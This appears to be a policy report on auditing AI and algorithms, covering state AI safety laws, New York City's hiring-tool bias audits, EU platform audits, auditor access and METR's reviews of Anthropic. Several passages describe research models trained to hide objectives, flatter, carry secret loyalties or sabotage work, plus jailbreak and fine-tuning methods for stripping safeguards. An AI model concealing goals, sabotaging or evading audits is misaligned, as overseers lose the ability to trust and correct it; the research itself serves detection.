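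Birch's framework requires one test per model, a short multiple-choice biology quiz. Birch adds safeguards only if a model answers every question correctly. The framework covers each of the other required topics in a vague sentence or two. Birch gave all four models the quiz, and none got a perfect score.

Alder's auditor would report a material deviation, along with the company's explanation and a recommendation, and might even conclude that Alder had not substantially complied. Birch's auditor would find substantial compliance and no material deviations. Birch would get the better report, even though Alder ran almost six times as many tests, with at least five on every model.

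This happens because the audit measures conformity, which is whether a developer followed its rules. It doesn't measure adequacy, which is whether those rules would keep the risk acceptably low if followed perfectly. Alder probably did more to reduce risk than Birch did, but neither report would establish that. Alder's auditor was still right to report the skipped test, which might have revealed that the late retraining had made the fourth model dangerous. It would be a mistake to treat Birch's clean report as evidence that its models are safe.

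A conformity audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. The act lets them change their frameworks at any time, as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. If Alder had dropped the test from its framework the day before the launch, there might have been no deviation to report, and the public might have learned of the change only after the model was in use. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would probably not count as a deviation either.

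Vague promises are just as easy to keep. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a framework containing the words "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can keep to without consulting anyone. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous, an auditor would first have had to decide what the company had promised.

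The act does deal with adequacy in a few places. A framework that ignores one of the ten topics fails, and the auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls. Under the ban on misleading statements, the auditor could also object if Birch told customers that its quiz proved its models couldn't help anyone build a weapon, unless the statement was made in good faith and reasonable. But the act doesn't require the quiz itself to be a good test.

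One defence of this limited audit is that methods for measuring safety are still immature. Another is that a conformity audit makes the framework more informative. Once outsiders know that Birch does what its framework describes, they can read the framework to see how little Birch does. This works only if someone reads the framework and it is specific enough to judge.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. An audit against those standards would still check conformity, but developers could no longer get a clean report by writing themselves easy rules.

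### New York's dropped audit and its possible return

New York considered a more demanding audit before Illinois did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have checked compliance with a section that also banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The auditor would therefore have had to judge adequacy, and Birch's quiz would have been hard to defend. The bill also required developers to write their safety rules in enough detail for a third party to check whether they had followed them. The attorney general could have read the full audit report on request.

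The coalition letter *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, published by the R Street Institute, objected to the annual audits, among other things, as a barrier for "upstart" developers. This objection seems overstated because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

The bill texts show that the audit requirement was removed from New York's AI safety bill before the legislature passed it, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the state "initially passed" the requirement and later stripped it out. The requirement was in the first amended version, which the New York State Senate labelled A, but version B dropped it, along with the rule about checkable detail. Version B became law on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark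 AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). So the governor's later changes can't have removed the audit.

Version B kept the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but without an auditor to check compliance. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became law in March 2026, replaced the whole act and left out the ban. Large developers in New York now have to publish a framework and describe how they use third parties, but they don't have to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit either.

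Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, has since tried to restore outside checks. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced in May, would require an annual report from a "third party verifier". The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, has the same text. The bills use the term verification, but the verifier would be auditing whether the developer followed its framework.

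The verifier would have to report every failure to follow the framework, including immaterial ones. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were legitimate and whether its statements to the public and the government were consistent with the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers.

| | New York bill, March 2025 | Illinois draft, 11 May 2026 | Illinois act | New York bills, 2026 |
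|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main criteria** | Safety duties, including a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Framework and disclosure duties | Framework and disclosure duties | The developer's framework |
| **Failures in the report** | Any identified | Any identified | Material deviations | Any |
| **What the state can see on request** | Full report | Report with only the redactions federal law requires | Report with the developer's redactions | Full report |
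| **Outcome** | Audit dropped before passage | Rewritten | Law, with audits from 2028 | Proposed |

The New York bills would also require the verifier to point out where a framework needs more clarity or detail. This would help with Birch's vague sentences but not with its quiz. The rule about the quiz is clear and Birch followed it, so the verifier would have no failure to report.

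## What the first compulsory algorithm audits produced

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, but two older laws already require companies to have algorithms audited every year. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024. Both laws, like the Illinois one, created a duty to hire an auditor before there was a settled method of auditing, though neither is about catastrophic risk.

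### New York's bias audit and the impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers that use "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that screens or scores candidates for a job or promotion. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

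The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. The tool in the example, at 0.75, falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

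Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that employers have a strong reason not to publish, because other discrimination laws still apply and a rejected candidate could use the published figure in court. They put the maximum penalty for ignoring the audit law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

### Why an absent audit proves nothing

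Wright and colleagues measured how many employers had complied about five months after the law took effect. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked everything the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

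The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they may have missed notices sent only to applicants.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because some don't use such tools and others have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules leave that decision largely to employers. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score.

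Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so when they find no audit on an employer's website, they can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The employer might also be waiting for its auditor to finish, have put the report somewhere hard to find, or have received bad results and kept them private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs, which is legal and leaves no audit to find.

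A longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), described in *Auditing the Audits*, had similar results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

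### What the published audits could hide

Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger collection and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each, and a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. Neither result is a good estimate of how biased hiring tools are in general, since employers with poor results may not have disclosed them.

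The ratios are also less reliable than they look. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know, and the calculation leaves these people out. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 200, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. If the tool selected all 50, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

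Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, because the missing people would all have to belong to one group. Assuming they had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

The city also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide disparities at each one. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the less favoured sex. In the combined data, the tool has selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. Combining data from different jobs at a single employer can have the same effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*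 (May 2026) criticised the city's official guidance because its worked example seems to merge all the data in this way.

Auditors with too little real data may use "test data" instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so a good result from them is not evidence that the tool is fair.

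The median score can also be the wrong cutoff for comparing groups. If an employer interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median and still have very different chances of an interview.

Few of these practices broke the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors claimed more than their evidence could support. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared tools had "passed", although it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

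### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and relied on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work well, because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved or how much weight the employer gave it. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17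 potential problems in the same audits. City officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped them spot more.

The department can't blame that second failure on the complaints system, since it already had the documents, or on the definition of who needs an audit, since these companies had published audits.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an official who watches a recruiter use a tool is much better placed to question the claim that its score hardly affects decisions. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers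 to prepare for stronger enforcement, although they write for a consultancy that sells these audits. None of the promises changes the law's definition of the tools it covers, so employers will still be the first to decide whether the law applies to them.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much clearer rule about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates each online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and publishes the list. Article 37 requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers the service's duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising, child protection and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees).

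The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation and usually an overall one as well. Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) adds a fourth outcome, a disclaimer, for cases where the auditor lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion. In the first round, Booking.com's auditor found that the company complied with 33 of its 80 applicable obligations and failed 17. The auditor reached no conclusion on the other 30.

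Large accounting firms audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round: EY audited ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist firm that has also produced many of the New York bias audits. (Zornetta gives nine for EY, but the total then comes to only 18.)

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

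| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Services with a published report** | 19 | 23 |
| **Overall opinion negative** | 84% | 83% |
| **Obligations: positive** | 72% | 79% |
| **Obligations: positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Obligations: negative** | 11% | 6% |

The share of obligations with a negative opinion almost halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed, because one or two failures can make the overall opinion negative. A service that fails 6% of 80 obligations has about five failures. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive overall opinion in 2025, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments.

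Auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them, including for faults that matter to users. In 2025, 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision.

It is harder to know whether platforms improved between the rounds. Some did fix faults. For example, the audit report on Google Play published by Google (2025) has a separate category for faults the company had already corrected. KPMG describes the trend as steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors. Its percentages for obligations also appear to exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, since they add up to 100 without them. The second round also included four new services.

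The third round of reports came out at the end of November 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found the reports so long and legalistic that they built an AI search tool to help people read them. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, this round's audits were due to cover more than before, including a code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that had signed it.

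### What the European opinions are worth

Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which means being confident enough to state that something is materially correct. This is a higher standard than having seen no sign that it is wrong. Yet the EU's detailed audit rules don't define a material error and leave much of the method to the auditor. Zornetta found that companies could also set many of their own benchmarks, much as Birch, the hypothetical developer with the easy quiz, could in Illinois.

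*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors handled three technical duties in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty bans personalised advertising to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the company sorted minors from adults properly, but gave no error rate or method. In Meta's audits, "reasonable certainty" about a user's age meant the age the user had stated. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would therefore count as an adult, and the auditors would find nothing wrong.

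TikTok's auditors were more candid about a different duty, on users' control over their recommendations. They explained that they couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year, and they gave a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues noticed a pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their work gave negative conclusions and those who made unsupported claims gave positive ones.

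That pattern comes from four reports, and the researchers saw only the public versions. YouTube's auditors may have put their error rates in a confidential annex, and TikTok's auditors were right not to give a positive opinion without enough evidence. Still, a reader of the public reports could easily conclude that TikTok performed worse than YouTube, when the difference may have been in how much the auditors disclosed.

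Solarova and colleagues think part of the problem is that accountants developed these methods for systems that stay the same unless someone changes them. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, so the result of a check may not hold a month later. They want auditors to run simulated accounts as well and record what the platform shows those accounts, for example to find out whether it personalises advertising to minors.

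Comparisons between platforms are unreliable for more mundane reasons too:

- Auditors label the same result differently. Google Play's report classes "partial compliance" as a kind of negative opinion, while Zornetta's table of results counts partly compliant and non-compliant obligations separately. By her table YouTube failed nothing in the first round, yet Compact reports that every service except Wikipedia received some negative conclusions.
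- Auditors treat official investigations differently. In 2025 the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of the relevant issues. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although it had no negative opinion on any single obligation.
- Auditors divide up the law differently. Wikipedia went from complying with all 77 of its obligations in 2024 to having the highest share of negative opinions in 2025. Its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the act, and KPMG counted each one against every obligation in the article, so a few failures could have produced much of that change.

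X is the most troubling case. In the first round, FTI Consulting found that the company had failed nine obligations. FTI also gave negative opinions on matters that the Commission was investigating, something the large accounting firms were trying to avoid, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. X then changed auditors, as only one other service did, and the new auditor found no failures at the level of individual obligations. X may have fixed all nine problems in a year, but the audit reports alone don't show whether it did or whether the different result came only from the change of auditor.

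Even FTI Consulting, the stricter auditor, found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary findings.

### Method, coverage or enforcement

New York's biggest failure was its definition of who needs an audit. Even a perfect audit method would not have helped with the 373 employers in the study that had no audit to read. Better enforcement would have helped, but officials would still have had to establish, one employer at a time, how much weight recruiters gave to a score. The city could have covered every tool that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer uses the result. That rule would have covered some harmless software and made more employers pay for audits, but a missing audit would then have been evidence of noncompliance.

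The other two failures were also real. The comptroller's review of the 32 companies is good evidence that enforcement was weak where coverage was not in dispute. Even if every employer had complied, the city would have had thousands of audits that used pooled data, left out some applicants and had no pass mark.

Europe largely avoided the coverage problem. By December 2025, all but two of the 25 services that owed an audit had published a report. KPMG could name the exceptions, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, because the Commission's list is public. Enforcement is also stronger. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission investigates platforms itself instead of waiting for an auditor to find a fault. Europe's main weakness is the audit method, because a positive opinion may rest on a thorough test or on little more than the company's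 own definition.

According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI will have to commission these audits too. They will cover duties such as assessing the risk of spreading illegal content, but not whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework.

The Illinois act resembles the European law more than it resembles New York's. Its thresholds don't depend on how a company uses its model, so a missing audit should be fairly easy to notice. A developer could still dispute how much computing power it used, but it couldn't avoid an audit by claiming that its staff don't pay much attention to the model. Illinois has done less to avoid Europe's problem with audit methods, because it also leaves much of the choice of method to the auditor.

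## What the auditor must be able to see

An auditor can judge only the evidence a developer lets them see, and most outside testers of AI models have had no more access than an ordinary user. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little for a serious audit. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal workings and train it further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues also introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

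These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale, because an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know who approved its release.

### Documents and black-box queries

Alder, the fictional developer, skipped a biological weapons test after retraining its fourth model. An auditor could confirm from Alder's public documents that the company had promised to test the exact version it released. But the auditor couldn't use those documents to verify that Alder had kept the promise, because Alder wrote them.

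With black-box access, the auditor could ask the fourth model for help with a biological weapon. If the model gave useful instructions, that would prove its safeguards can fail. But a hundred refusals wouldn't prove that the model always refuses, because nobody can try every possible wording. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying problem.

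The auditor also couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want more access for audits that need to be rigorous. Google went further in favoring black-box testing when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

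### Versions without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains in the model. An auditor can look for it by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The developer can save the auditor this work by providing a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.

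This kind of access can support a claim about what a criminal could do with stolen weights. If Alder's model is no help with biological weapons even after a skilled auditor has removed its safeguards, Alder has a much better argument than if the model merely refuses. But tests on the stripped version can't establish how well the safeguards protect the public product, so the auditor has to test that product too.

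### Weights and internal workings

An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use those calculations to find an input that makes the model misbehave. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Attackers can benefit from this method even when they don't have the target model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model and then tried on the closed ones.

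White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers each group gets. White-box access also lets them train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier does no better than chance, this supports the claim that the model isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor has learned less, because the model's internal activity can reflect a user's politics even when its answers aren't tailored to them.

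However, an auditor who has only the weights can't confirm that the public is using the same model, or tell which tests Alder ran before the launch.

### Records and interviews

Only organisational evidence would reliably expose Alder's skipped test. The auditor could compare the date of the last biological weapons test with the date of the retraining, then read the log of the release decision to find out who knew. Interviews could show whether staff considered the test unnecessary or felt they had no time for it. This evidence could support the claim that Alder broke its own rule, but it couldn't show whether the retrained model was dangerous, because nobody had tested it.

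Records also help auditors run better technical tests. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor who has those settings doesn't need to repeat the work. An auditor who knows which tests the company ran can concentrate on what it missed.

Because the company keeps the records, it could leave some out. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting as a partial remedy. The auditor adds up the computing power that the company's known projects used and compares the total with what the company had available. A large gap could mean poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run. Compute accounting is technically difficult, so Brundage and colleagues expect most auditors to take claims about computing power on trust for now.

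### Anthropic's blind auditing game

In 2025, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested how much access matters by hiding a problem in a model and asking teams of researchers to find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, instead of doing what users wanted. The model learned of 52 invented biases that these graders might have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

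Four teams, none of which knew the objective, had a few days to investigate the model. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, the interface that software developers use, and failed despite extensive efforts.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had limited access, and it may have been weaker or unluckier than the others. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

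A follow-up suggests that both did. In July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play the same game, which they could do many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so 42% of the time. Tools for studying the model's internal workings and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

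The original researchers also found a method that required neither weights nor training data. Anthropic had trained the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. An auditor can't do this in an ordinary chat window, but a developer could easily allow it without sharing any weights.

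Later evidence is less favourable to white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then had ten guesses at what each model was hiding. With ordinary chat it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that used the models' internals did worse. They raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, and often lowered it on the hardest ones.

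Auditors may still need deeper access. None of the 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data, which had been useful in the earlier game, and some of the hidden behaviours, including flattery, also appeared in ordinary answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had a tool that produced good evidence but didn't use it or didn't recognise what the evidence meant. A legal right to inspect a model's weights may therefore achieve little unless the auditor knows how to analyse them.

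Auditors may also need to know how a company uses its own models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. The models behaved much better on most unrelated tasks, so an outsider unfamiliar with Anthropic's internal work might have missed the sabotage.

An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the three saboteurs and two harmless models. An Anthropic researcher used these transcripts to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among the transcripts. An auditor who receives only a company's summary of its tests could also miss a saboteur.

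### How developers can protect their secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deep access. Competitors could learn training methods from a careless auditor, especially one that also works for those competitors, and thieves could get hold of the weights. Some information also matters to national security, and export controls may prevent a company from showing it to foreign nationals.

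Auditors can examine many secrets without taking them away, by working at the developer's offices on company laptops that record what they do and prevent copying. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit facilities in person. Companies considering a merger similarly use a "clean team", a small group that can read the other company's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. A developer could also split the work among auditors so that no single auditor learns everything.

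A developer can let remote auditors run white-box tests on its servers without letting them download the weights. It can also give auditors a mock version of the model to write and debug their tests on, then run those tests on the real model itself. Neither method is perfectly safe. Casper and colleagues warn that some calculations based on the weights could let someone reconstruct them, though a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless. They want a process for settling disputes when a developer considers a request too risky.

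The controls also need to protect the auditor's tests, because a developer that can see them can prepare its next model for them. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip, could keep the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

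The risk of leaks is a better argument for careful access than for no access. AI companies already trust their employees with these secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire those employees. Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, but aren't sure that companies could give outsiders equally strong reasons to follow security rules.

A company may still refuse to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors then draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can, unless the company has a good reason. TikTok's auditors did something similar in Europe when they gave a negative opinion because they lacked evidence. In Illinois, the outcome of a dispute over access would depend on which materials are "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

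### What each AI Assurance Level takes on trust

An auditor who spent three weeks asking a chatbot questions and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
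|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Black-box tests for a few weeks or months, some internal documents and a few interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Grey-box tests over several months, internal records, and interviews across several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
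| **AAL-3, high** | White-box access for several years, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, separate audit teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat and well-studied cryptography has no hidden flaws | Several million dollars a year |

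An AAL-1 auditor would probably catch Alder's skipped test only if Alder's own documents revealed it. An AAL-2 auditor would check release records directly and could catch it if the fourth launch was in the sample. But if Alder had forged a test result, the AAL-2 auditor might well believe it, since audits at this level are much better at detecting carelessness than fraud. At AAL-3, auditors would review major decisions as the company made them, which would make forgery much harder. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties and think the United States and China might need it to trust an AI agreement.

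In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that his institute was planning its own pilot audits.

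METR, the research organisation that studies AI agents, has since come fairly close to AAL-2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence about how they controlled their agents. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published, but METR wrote that they had no editorial control.

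METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same kind of access to internal systems as employees.

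This work fits AAL-2 in length and depth, but METR was answering one question, and a full AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety and security practices more broadly. Nobody appears to have piloted AAL-3 or AAL-4.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are low, and asks METR to review some of them. Such a review is usually narrower than an audit, because the reviewer starts from the company's argument instead of building a separate one.

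In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the people using it. METR read the unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it considered several of the supporting claims weak and knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Even with access to confidential evidence, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

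Access has varied a lot between reviews. For one review of Anthropic's February risk report, the reviewers received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their October review solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

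In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR had the private version of the report and extensive internal data from its eleven weeks at the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

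Anthropic's private report was less reassuring than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2.

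In wider findings published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see part of the basis for this estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

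METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

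Anthropic's reason is serious, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. The lack of redactions in the October review doesn't make it more open, because its reviewers had seen much less. But under these terms the company decides what to remove, and the public has to trust METR's account of evidence it can't examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive the full report, which would let someone besides the auditor and the company check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a problem.

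## What test results can and cannot prove

An auditor with full access to a model still has to judge it from a limited number of tests. A model could easily complete 1,000 typical test tasks without doing anything harmful and still cause harm thousands of times a day when widely used.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

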